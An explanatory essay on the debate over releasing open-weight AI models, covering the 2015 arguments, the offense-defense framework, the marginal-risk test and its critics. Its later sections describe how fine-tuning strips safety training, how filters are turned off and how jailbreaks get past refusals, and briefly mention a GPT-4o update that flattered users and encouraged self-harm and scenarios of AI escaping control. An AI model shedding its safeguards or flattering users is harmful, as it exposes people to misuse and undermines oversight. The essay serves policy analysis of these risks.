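# How real open-weight models changed the offense-defense debate over AI openness

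## The 2015 dispute over open AI and the theory behind it

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. Companies in China and the United States publish such models, but whether they should has been disputed for years. Supporters say that wide access spreads the benefits of AI and gives defenders the same tools as attackers. Critics reply that criminals can download a model as easily as anyone else, and that its developer cannot take it back afterwards. The dispute predates these models and took shape in December 2015, when the founders of OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory, proposed giving powerful AI to everyone. For years, neither side had a powerful AI to examine.

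A model's weights are the numbers that make up the model. During training, a program adjusts them after each example or batch of examples to improve the model's answers. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The weights of an open-weight model are public, whether or not the developer also publishes the training code and data. Most developers do not, which is why Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, prefer the term to "open source". The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through the developer's service. The difference matters most when a model has a fault, because the developer of a closed model can repair it for every user at once, while people who have downloaded open weights may ignore any update.

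Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples to change its behavior. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to take medical notes, or a university might adapt one to a language with few speakers.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It adjusts the same weights as the rest of training, so anyone who has the weights can try to undo it by fine-tuning in the opposite direction. Releasing weights therefore proved different in an important way from releasing the code, algorithms and ideas that people argued about in 2015.

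### AI in many hands

In May 2015, Sam Altman, of the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed the entrepreneur Elon Musk to propose the project that became OpenAI. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so he thought someone other than Google should build it first. He suggested that the project's technology belong to the world. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of documents from a later lawsuit and from OpenAI.

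OpenAI launched on December 11, 2015, with $1 billion in pledges and with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. In its launch statement, OpenAI (2015) said it would encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world, but it did not list trained weights. The statement originally expressed the wish that AI be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) quoted that wording the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it a day later. The copy on OpenAI's website now ends at "as possible", and critics were quoting that shorter version within the week.

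Altman and Musk gave their reasons for open AI in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which argued against them, quoted the interview at length. Altman wanted AI "made freely available to everyone" and feared "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Levy asked what would happen if Dr. Evil used the freely available AI. Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the few who are not, and that many AIs would likewise hold the occasional bad actor in check. He thought the really bad situation would be one AI far more powerful than everything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Musk thought "the best defense against the misuse of AI" was to put it in as many hands as possible.

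This argument relies on well-meaning people outnumbering malicious ones, but it also requires three other conditions. People must be able to control the AIs they hold. Those AIs must be roughly equal in strength, since a thousand weak systems may be no match for a strong one. Most importantly, defense must be about as easy as attack. Honest people benefit from outnumbering burglars because a burglar has to break in repeatedly, but a majority helps much less against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

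### Alexander's race

Alexander replied on December 17 with a parable. In it, a group of prominent people in the 1920s foresee the atomic bomb and fear that a single nation will control it. They discover a bomb that needs no uranium and can be built from Model T Ford parts alone, but that usually blows up the hemisphere when it fails. They mail the instructions to every household. This prevents any country from monopolizing the weapon, but both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

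He objected that Altman and Musk kept asking who would use a superhuman AI, when he doubted that anybody could. So he replaced Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and is willing to test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral does not worry about that and wants to finish first. Skipping the safety work saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins any even race. The hope had been that the ablest researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving the careful side a lead. Publication removes that lead and lets the most careless person in the world set the pace for everybody. Dr. Good finds the principles, posts them and pauses to test, while Dr. Amoral downloads them, "sticks them in his supercomputer" and switches it on.

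Alexander conceded that how much this matters depends on how fast AI improves. If AI moves gradually from below human ability to above it, there will be many systems of similar strength, people can adjust them along the way, and OpenAI's plan makes sense. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from the intelligence of a cow to remaking the solar system within about a month. His evidence came from evolution, which took twenty million years to get from horned cows to hominids with spears, but only some tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. If that last step needed little more than a bigger brain, a researcher who had the basic principles might achieve it by simulating more neurons. The period in which everyone has an AI would then be too short to protect anyone.

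He also raised the control problem, the difficulty of making an AI do what its designers intend. After years of engineering and tens of millions of users, Google Maps still sometimes routed people over cliffs. Google patched those errors, but a system smarter than its makers might resist being patched. Its makers would have to find its faults while it was still weak, and he argued that an open race would not give them enough time.

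Alexander thought the harm that OpenAI hoped to prevent was small by comparison. He pointed out that Microsoft had once looked like a permanent monopolist, until Apple and Google overtook it. He also argued that copies of software cost next to nothing and that governments restrain companies that grow too strong. This is the weakest part of the essay, because it relies on the government noticing in time and does little to address fears about the government's own AI.

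Bill Hibbard, who was campaigning for transparency in AI, replied three months later in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016). He expected the first human-level AI to need computing on a scale that only a few institutions possessed. The winner of the race would already be using its machines fairly efficiently, leaving little room for efficiency gains to drive an intelligence explosion. The AI would also have to learn by interacting with the world, which takes time and is hard to hide. For these reasons, he thought Dr. Amoral could not build such an AI unnoticed.

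Hibbard's premise that computing is scarce also counted against Altman's argument, because if it is true, publication does not produce many equal AIs. Hibbard expected a few large ones, whose owners would use them to make money and spend it on more intelligence. He wanted openness so that the public could watch those owners. Volkswagen had been able to misdescribe its emissions software because the code was a trade secret, and Hibbard pointed out that nobody had explained how to tell whether Dr. Good really was good.

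### Bostrom's accounting

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, observed that people who worked on AI safety also disagreed among themselves, and many of them feared concentrated power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* informed much of Alexander's essay, judged in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that more openness would probably help in the near term by spreading useful techniques. He worried about the last stage before AI surpassed people, mainly because openness tightens the race between developers.

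In a close race, a developer can't pause to work on safety without losing its lead. Suppose a control mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a two-year lead could wait that long and still be first, but one with a lead of weeks would be overtaken by a less careful competitor. Similarly, if safety measures make a system run a hundred times slower, only a developer far ahead can use them. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

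Bostrom doubted that many AIs would keep each other in check, partly because AIs that different laboratories build from the same published code may all contain the same flaw. He also questioned whether defense would keep up. Suppose that biotechnology matures to the point where an organism that wrecks the natural environment is cheap to make but prohibitively expensive to guard against. If many independent parties have the organism, one of them will eventually release it, whether by accident, for blackmail or in a war. If each of a thousand parties has a one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent.

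In his analysis, whether openness spreads power depends on what is scarce. Once everybody has the algorithms, access to computing power matters more, and those who are already wealthy can get more of it. If computing power is plentiful and the missing piece is an idea, a small group may develop AI first. A deliberately simple model in his notes illustrates the case where ideas are scarce. Each researcher finds any given key idea at a rate *r* per year, and AI needs *k* such ideas. A lone researcher who works for *y* years finds a given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and all of them with probability p^k. For a group of *n* researchers, these probabilities are q = 1 − e^(−rny) and q^k. The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to find all the ideas, a ratio that rises steeply as *k* grows.

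If *ry* is 0.1 and everyone works in secret and must find five ideas unaided, a group of ten is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed as a person working alone. If four of the five ideas have already been published, the group is less than seven times as likely to succeed. Openness therefore favors small teams when ideas are the bottleneck and those with the most hardware when hardware is. Bostrom wrote that nobody yet knew whether ideas or hardware would be the bottleneck.

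He did not oppose all openness. Developers fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance, because performance gives quicker feedback, so outside critics should help safety most. He thought openness about safety methods was almost wholly good. A laboratory could also start open and close later, although its promise to share is a poor guarantee if it can withdraw it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, expressed similar ideas in an email that Willison (2024) quotes.

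### The premise nobody could test

Altman, Alexander and Bostrom all pictured powerful AI as essentially a method that, once published, would let anyone with a large enough computer build the strongest system there is. OpenAI promised papers and code, Alexander's Dr. Amoral downloads plans, and Bostrom's working definition of openness covers source code, platforms, algorithms and scientific insights. Bostrom came closest of the three to doubting this view, since he treated hardware as a possible bottleneck, and Hibbard rejected it outright.

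Alexander later acknowledged this assumption in a footnote to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026. He explained that he and other early objectors "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They had imagined algorithms that could leak and make every recipient a frontier laboratory. He now thought that the holder of an open-weight model can use it but not improve it.

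The models that companies later published give recipients both less and more than people imagined in 2015. Downloading a model doesn't provide the money or computers needed to train the next one, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. But the download is a finished model, which works even for people who could never have built one from published plans. The old fear that publication lets anyone overtake the leading developers is therefore weaker, while the fear that it equips people of modest means is somewhat stronger.

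The other premises could not be tested in 2015 either. Altman's argument assumed that AIs would obey their owners and that defenses would hold. Alexander's assumed that takeoff would be fast, that AI would be hard to control, and that careful people would be in the lead. OpenAI described the systems of the time as impressive but narrow, and experiments on a program that recognized objects in photographs could not settle any of these questions.

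### Who gains more from publication

Altman's claim about good majorities and Bostrom's about cheap organisms both concern the offense-defense balance. Scholars of international relations use this term for the relative ease of attacking and defending, and have applied it to machine guns and cyberweapons. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) extended it to knowledge by asking whether publishing a piece of research helps those who would misuse it more than those who would prevent the misuse.

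By then the debate was about a real model, GPT-2, which wrote passable prose. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published it to show that withholding was futile, and one of them pointed out that security researchers usually wait only about a month before going public. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the analogy with computer security held, and broke the question into parts.

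Shevlane and Dafoe first asked whether attackers would have gained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from one another. A state with its own AI researchers may gain little from a publication, but they warned against using the most capable adversary as the test, since many others have neither the talent nor the computers. They also did not accept the justification that another laboratory will soon publish the same thing, and told researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to do. The later notion of marginal risk differs on this point because it compares a release with what people can already obtain.

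The effect of a publication also depends on whether each side can use what it gets. The people who gain most can use what is published but could not have produced it themselves. The two authors call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and where it lies depends on what the publisher releases. A scientific insight helps strong researchers who had come close to finding it. Code helps weaker researchers, who could not have written it from the paper. Weights help people who cannot pay for training, a group that grows as training gets more expensive.

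Last, defenders must be able to act on the knowledge. Publication may alert them to a danger they had overlooked, or lead more people to work on a remedy. That helps little if no remedy exists, or if millions of people would have to change their habits to adopt it. Shevlane and Dafoe thought defenders against AI misuse would often face this second obstacle, because AI can imitate people. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which no software update can remove. Detectors may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade them, and screening phone calls would involve surveillance and false alarms.

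The two authors tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They made no measurements and left out every benefit of open science other than security, so a reader could accept the whole framework and still favor release.

### Software flaws and pathogens

The framework is easiest to see in the two fields where people most fear misuse of AI. In software, programmers can often patch a flaw within weeks. The patch closes the hole completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own. These conditions favor disclosure, at least once the maker has had time to prepare.

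Knowledge of how to make a dangerous virus is different because defenders may be unable to act on the warning. Developing a vaccine can take many years, and HIV still has none. Shevlane and Dafoe place nuclear engineering further along the same scale, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker. Physical locks fall in between. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock systems one by one.

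Secrecy can also do harm, even in biology. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a team that reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 but withheld its genetic sequence because existing antitoxins seemed useless against it. Withholding the sequence also kept most other laboratories from working on a treatment. When some of them obtained the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin did neutralize the toxin. In another case, in 2001, Australian researchers published an account of an altered mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Some experts thought the publication would help anyone who wanted to modify smallpox. Others credited it with prompting work on smallpox drugs, and one such study appeared ten years later.

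Lewis and colleagues drew a rule from such cases that applies directly to open weights. Publishing something easy to discover adds little risk if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because they already know it. It can add more risk if the attackers are many and unskilled, because most of them would never have discovered it themselves.

Software's advantage over biology, that its flaws can be repaired quickly, has weakened lately. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview off general release and let about 50 partners use it to look for software flaws. They found more than 10,000 serious ones. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) write in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that at this scale, people may discover flaws faster than they can check and repair them. They still consider thirty days' warning before a release useful for software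 but a poor measure of readiness in biology. A patch is still quicker than a vaccine, but the case for disclosure relies on quick repair, which now depends on how many repairs are needed at once.

Argument alone could not settle which of these conditions hold for AI. Several questions had to wait for models that people could download and test:

- Does safety training survive once anyone can fine-tune the weights, and how much effort does it take to remove?
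- How much better does an unskilled person do at a dangerous task with a model than with books and the internet?
- What can open-weight models do by themselves, and how far behind the best closed models are they?
- Can people who hold the weights make a model much stronger, or only redirect the abilities it already has?
- After a release, who makes better use of the model, attackers or defenders, and do repairs keep pace?

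## The marginal-risk test and its critics

By 2023 people could download capable models, and researchers began testing them with requests for harmful material, such as a fraudulent email or information about a pathogen. In several studies, they counted a model's compliance as evidence against releasing weights. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford University policy brief from December 2023, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues objected that such a demonstration lacks a comparison. They asked about the marginal risk of a release, meaning the risk that open-weight models add to what people already face from closed models or from older technology such as search engines.

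The comparison makes several results look less alarming. A model may describe a dangerous pathogen, but so do Wikipedia and the US National Academies of Sciences, and an attacker would still need a laboratory, equipment and experience. A model can write a convincing fraudulent email, but the main danger is the malicious software that comes with it. Propagandists can generate any amount of text and still struggle to get it seen, because online platforms control how far it spreads.

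Bommasani and colleagues found little rigorous evidence of marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. The evidence of harm was better for AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. Policymakers were then considering licenses for models that take a great deal of computing to train, but the image models used in these cases take far less, so the licenses would not have covered them.

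In February 2024 most of the same group, with many new co-authors, published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which set out six steps for assessing marginal risk. The steps were adapted from threat modeling, which computer security specialists use to think through an attack before it happens. Some of the 25 authors had a stake in the dispute because they worked for Meta, Hugging Face or EleutherAI, which publish or host open-weight models.

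### Five properties of open weights

Kapoor and colleagues started from five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. More people can get them, even when the developer tries to limit access. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who accepted a noncommercial license, and the weights soon leaked. People can also customize open-weight models further than closed developers allow, including by removing their safety training. They can run the models on their own machines, so a hospital can use one without sending patient records to another company. The developer cannot withdraw a model after releasing it. It also cannot monitor or moderate the model's use, although a company that hosts the model for others could do some of this.

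The benefits come from the same properties. Researchers can look inside a model and repeat old experiments on it, whereas closed developers regularly retire the models that earlier studies relied on. Users can decide what a model should do. Since the five properties are the same for every kind of misuse, we cannot use them to tell which kinds a release makes worse. Kapoor and colleagues therefore examined one kind at a time.

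### The six steps, applied to software flaws

One of their two worked cases is the automated search for security flaws in software.

An analyst first identifies the threat by specifying what the attackers would do, who they are and what resources they have. In this case, the attackers would use a model to find flaws they can exploit, and they might be lone hackers, small groups or states. "Cyberattacks" would be too broad a label because it also covers threats such as writing malicious software, which needs its own analysis.

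The next step in the test is to assess the risk that exists without open-weight models. Attackers had long used "fuzzing" programs, which feed software masses of odd inputs until it breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. They also had the advantage of needing to succeed only once.

The third step covers existing defenses. Organizations layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything. They can run the same search tools as attackers and fix the flaws they find, and many pay outsiders who report others.

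The analyst then looks for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for software flaws with an open-weight model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear which models the tools used. The comparison with closed models did not provide strong evidence against openness either. ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 both spotted a known flaw in a piece of code. OpenAI could in principle watch for such requests, but honest programmers make them too, and a provider cannot easily tell them from malicious users.

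The fifth step is to assess how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Researchers had already used language models to extend the coverage of a popular fuzzing tool, and Google was using them to explain what malicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do, which helps them use automated analysis.

Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the offense-defense balance would not change dramatically as models improved.

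These assumptions matter more now than they did in 2024. The answer to the third step was that defenders can search for flaws first and repair what they find. That answer is no longer enough by itself, because models such as Claude Mythos Preview may find flaws faster than people can repair them. Anyone who repeats the analysis today has to reassess the evidence and the ease of defense, so the low rating that open weights received for hacking in 2024 can't be assumed to still hold.

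Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about their other case, sexual images made of someone without consent. They found the marginal risk considerable and plausible defenses hard. Such images existed long before open-weight image models, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. But people can fine-tune an open-weight model to depict a particular person, and once they share the result, others can use it without expertise. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop. Kapoor and colleagues thought that platforms could still take down the images and the fine-tuned models, but that nobody could stop the spread of the general ones.

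### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues then graded seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse that critics had associated with open models. The table gives their grades for how fully each study covered each step.

| Misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defenses | Marginal risk | Ease of defense | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted email scams | full | partial | none | none | partial | none |
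| Cyberattacks | partial | none | partial | none | partial | none |
| Disinformation | full | partial | none | none | partial | full |
| Biological weapons | full | none | partial | none | none | none |
| Voice-cloning scams | full | partial | partial | partial | partial | full |
| Nonconsensual sexual images | full | partial | none | partial | partial | none |
| Child sexual abuse images | full | full | full | full | full | full |

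Most of the studies described a threat clearly but neglected the comparison needed to establish marginal risk. Four presented no evidence of marginal risk, and four did not discuss their assumptions. Musser's 2023 study of disinformation, for example, showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write but left out the cost of distributing it, including running accounts and avoiding moderators. Kapoor and colleagues thought this cost was probably larger than the cost of writing. Gopal and colleagues (2023) asked whether future open weights would give untrained people access to pandemic viruses, but did not compare the model's help with what is available on the internet or consider how such people might proceed without AI.

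The one complete study, by Thiel and colleagues (2023), concerned images of child sexual abuse. As a baseline, they found that less than 1 percent of the material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They traced most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models. They also described the harm that more of it would cause, such as overwhelming the police with images they must check for real victims.

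Kapoor and colleagues wrote the grading scheme, chose the studies and graded them. Most of the studies had not set out to measure marginal risk, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. The grades therefore show that researchers had rarely examined marginal risk, not that this risk is low for biological weapons or anything else.

### Who has to prove the danger

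Critics of the marginal-risk test argue that it encourages people to confuse a lack of evidence of marginal risk with evidence that there is none. Kapoor and colleagues advised policymakers to consider further intervention if research showed the marginal risk to be significant. In practice, this leaves the burden of proof with whoever wants to restrict a release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an analysis of policy for advanced open-weight models, accepts that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, but warns that this absence "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety".

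The objection is stronger because a developer can later publish a model it wrongly withheld but cannot recall one it wrongly released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) makes this asymmetry central to its advice. The framework is notable because one of the two organizations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself.

Defenders of the test can reply that the opposite rule would stop nearly every release, since no developer can prove that a general-purpose tool will never help a criminal. Withholding a model also prevents some research and competition. But Kapoor and colleagues conceded that their six steps do not count those losses and offer no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks. They also conceded that an analyst can only assess dangers that somebody has thought of. They set aside the possibility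 that AI escapes human control, which was Alexander's main worry in 2015.

Much of this disagreement is about how well anyone can measure marginal risk. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the marginal approach in its 2024 report on open weights, which the president had ordered, but judged the marginal risks and benefits extremely difficult to quantify. If that is right, whoever has to prove the size of the risk will usually fail, so the outcome depends largely on who bears the burden of proof.

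NTIA proposed watching for early warning signs instead. The abilities of the best closed models are one such sign, because open-weight models will probably have similar abilities within months or years. Governments could then study a danger before it appeared in open-weight models, which cannot be withdrawn once released.

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Policymakers who act before the evidence is strong may impose useless rules, and those who wait may allow serious harm. The report places part of the burden on developers, saying they should evaluate the risks before releasing weights and go beyond the evaluations used for closed models to account for malicious fine-tuning.

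### Compared with what?

The size of a marginal risk depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical case, 10 in 100 untrained people can complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, 17 with the best existing open-weight model, and 18 with a leading closed model, whose safeguards they sometimes get around. A company wants to release an open-weight model with which 19 succeed. That is nine more successes per hundred than with the internet alone, two more than with the earlier open-weight model, and one more than with the closed model. The company and its critics could agree on all of these figures and still disagree about whether the release adds much risk.

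Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate two kinds of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models that people can already use. They reviewed major developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which kind of baseline applied. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, lists other possible baselines, including human performance and a company's own previous model.

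Comparing a release with closed models has the odd consequence that the release looks safer when closed developers protect their models poorly. If the closed model's safeguards held perfectly, it would give attackers no help, and the company in the example would have to compare its release with the weaker open-weight model. Kapoor and colleagues were right to insist that analysts test those safeguards instead of assuming that they work. But the comparison is fair only if analysts also test the open-weight model with the modifications an attacker could make. Tse and colleagues' rule is that developers should judge open weights by what a well-resourced person could extract from them through fine-tuning.

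Comparing a release with earlier open-weight models is more contentious. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) accept that comparing a new model with those already available can be useful. But they object to approving open-weight releases on the grounds that they add little risk beyond earlier ones. They call this "a slippery slope", since each release would help justify the next.

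*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) partly defends the marginal approach. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, it usually makes sense to limit the increase in risk that AI causes. But the limit should be an absolute amount of harm, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. The paper leaves open whether the baseline should include competitors' current models, or even those they will probably release soon. Counting likely future releases would let each company justify recklessness by predicting that the others would be reckless.

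Some companies' policies already let them weaken their precautions when a competitor releases a similar model with fewer precautions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks Google DeepMind down for such a provision. Marginal risk is easier to estimate than total risk, and GovAI considers it a sensible measure in general, but these provisions let competitors set the standard.

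The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* attacks the test more bluntly. The writer imagines a virus laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. The writer thinks the existence of other careless laboratories would not make this acceptable, and that AI companies should not excuse their own risks in that way. A commenter objected that there are only three to ten leading developers, so each one's share of the risk should be at least about a tenth of the total. The writer disagreed and began a counterexample with three developers, each with an independent 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The counterexample works, because two such developers bring the chance to 96 percent and a third raises it to 99.2 percent. The third adds only 3.2 percentage points, though it is exactly as dangerous as the others.

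In that calculation, 3.2 points is the difference one developer can make by stopping if the other two will continue regardless. But if all three reason this way, all three will continue, whereas an agreement among them to stop would remove the whole risk. Shevlane and Dafoe had this problem in mind in 2020 when they told researchers to ask what they would want the entire field to do.

A fixed baseline avoids some of these problems, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to build one. Analysts first estimate each part of a harmful scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert opinion. They then repeat the estimates with the models and take the difference. The procedure is harder to apply to scenarios in which AI escapes control, because these cannot happen without AI.

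A fixed baseline also has a drawback for decisions about a single release. It attributes to the newest model risk that earlier models created, which withholding the newest one would not remove. A developer therefore needs a current baseline to know what its decision will change. A government that wants to know whether society has become less safe needs a fixed one, so the developer's answer does not settle the government's question.

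### How small increases accumulate

The most damaging objection to a moving baseline is that small increases in risk compound. If a regulator permits any release that adds no more than 10 percent to the existing risk, then ten successive releases that each add 5 percent would all be allowed. Together they would raise a starting risk of 100 to 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163.

| Release | Risk after it | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
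|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.0 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 110.3 | 5% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 127.6 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 162.9 | 5% | 63% |

Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises risk by up to 10 percent, and resets the baseline after each one. Ten releases that each raise risk by 5 percent would all pass, but together they would raise it by about 63 percent. Fifteen would more than double it. If the regulator kept the original baseline, the same limit would stop the second release. Compounding explains only part of the rise, since ten increases of 5 points each would still add 50 percent. A percentage limit also permits larger absolute increases as the baseline rises, so the tenth release could add 7.8 points of risk, compared with 5 for the first.

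Small steps are also hard to detect. Suppose 20 in 100 people succeed at a task with existing tools and 21 in 100 succeed with a new model, a relative increase of 5 percent. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 25,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting this difference. A much smaller trial would probably find no significant difference, and this could happen ten times in a row.

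The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), citing Alaga and Chen, also warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a substantial increase in total risk, even when each one looks acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the absolute level of risk climbs without anyone noticing. Older fields of safety engineering guard against this by estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, and then how much total risk remains after precautions, which a marginal figure leaves out.

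None of these sources measured a real accumulation of risk, and the example's assumptions may not hold. The risks from separate releases do not always add up, because attackers tend to use the best model they can get, so ten equally capable models may add little more risk than the first did. Defenses also improve. If each release raises the risk by 5 percent and defenses then cut it by 5 percent, the risk after ten releases is about 2 percent lower than at the start, because 1.05 × 0.95 is slightly less than one. Accumulation is a serious danger when each new model is more capable than the last and defenders do not keep pace.

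Tse and colleagues take the objection seriously but keep the marginal test. They would still compare each release with existing models, and apply the heaviest scrutiny to one that surpasses the best closed models. They also say developers should periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. This is a reasonable repair, but it only works if someone tracks the total risk, which requires measuring against a fixed baseline.

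Such measurements are still uncommon. Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models, but they base this on the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, not on a new count. In a broader and more recent survey, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four practices for evaluating open-weight models and looked for them in 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. This total does not count baseline comparisons separately, but it suggests that most developers have yet to adapt their testing to the particular risks of publishing weights.

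## What happens to safety training once weights are public

Safety training offers little protection once anyone can change the weights. In 2023 researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models without loss of general ability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts the computing cost at less than $200. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. A company that adapts a model for schools might therefore damage its safeguards without knowing.

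Safeguards were still only a minor obstacle in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes the tests as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but its refusals did not persist.

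The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave GLM-5.2 a more mixed report in July 2026. The model would help develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. But it seemed to resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that people who run the model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards no matter how well it resists jailbreaks. Soon afterwards both agencies tested Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, and TechInformed reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking either.

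These tests mostly show how weak the safeguards were at release, which is partly the developer's choice. According to Just Security, a DeepSeek model refused none of CAISI's requests for help with online fraud and hacking. A developer could train a model to refuse more such requests, but the Llama 2 result suggests that those refusals would not last.

### Why refusals go and knowledge stays

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens. Safety training comes later and is far shorter. It changes how the model responds to certain requests but leaves most of that knowledge in place.

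*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study by Jain and colleagues that compares the effect of fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Henderson and colleagues found evidence for this view when their fine-tuned models complied with kinds of harmful requests that had not appeared in the new training data. The fine-tuning could hardly have taught the models all of those things, so it must have removed a general restraint on abilities they already had.

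This also explains why removing refusals costs less than training them in. A developer has to make a model refuse across thousands of situations without refusing too often, while someone removing the refusals doesn't have to teach the model anything new.

### What a closed developer gives up

Besides relying on refusals, developers of closed models monitor requests for signs of misuse. A developer cannot do this once people run the model on their own machines.

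Filters are separate programs that screen requests and answers. A developer can publish them alongside the weights, and a business that wants a well-behaved product may well use them. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who has the model can easily turn the filters off. Account bans and identity checks no longer apply, because nobody needs an account, and users can choose whether to install patches.

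Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer withdraw it, and this is the hardest safeguard to replace. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not have recalled. Websites that host models can remove them, which deters casual users, but copies remain. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released one model through BitTorrent, a network in which users pass files directly to one another.

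Only the safeguards built into a model's weights remain after release, and refusals last only until someone trains them away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that refusals still stop people who lack the skill or motive to remove them. This protection is limited because one skilled person can share an altered model with everyone else. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

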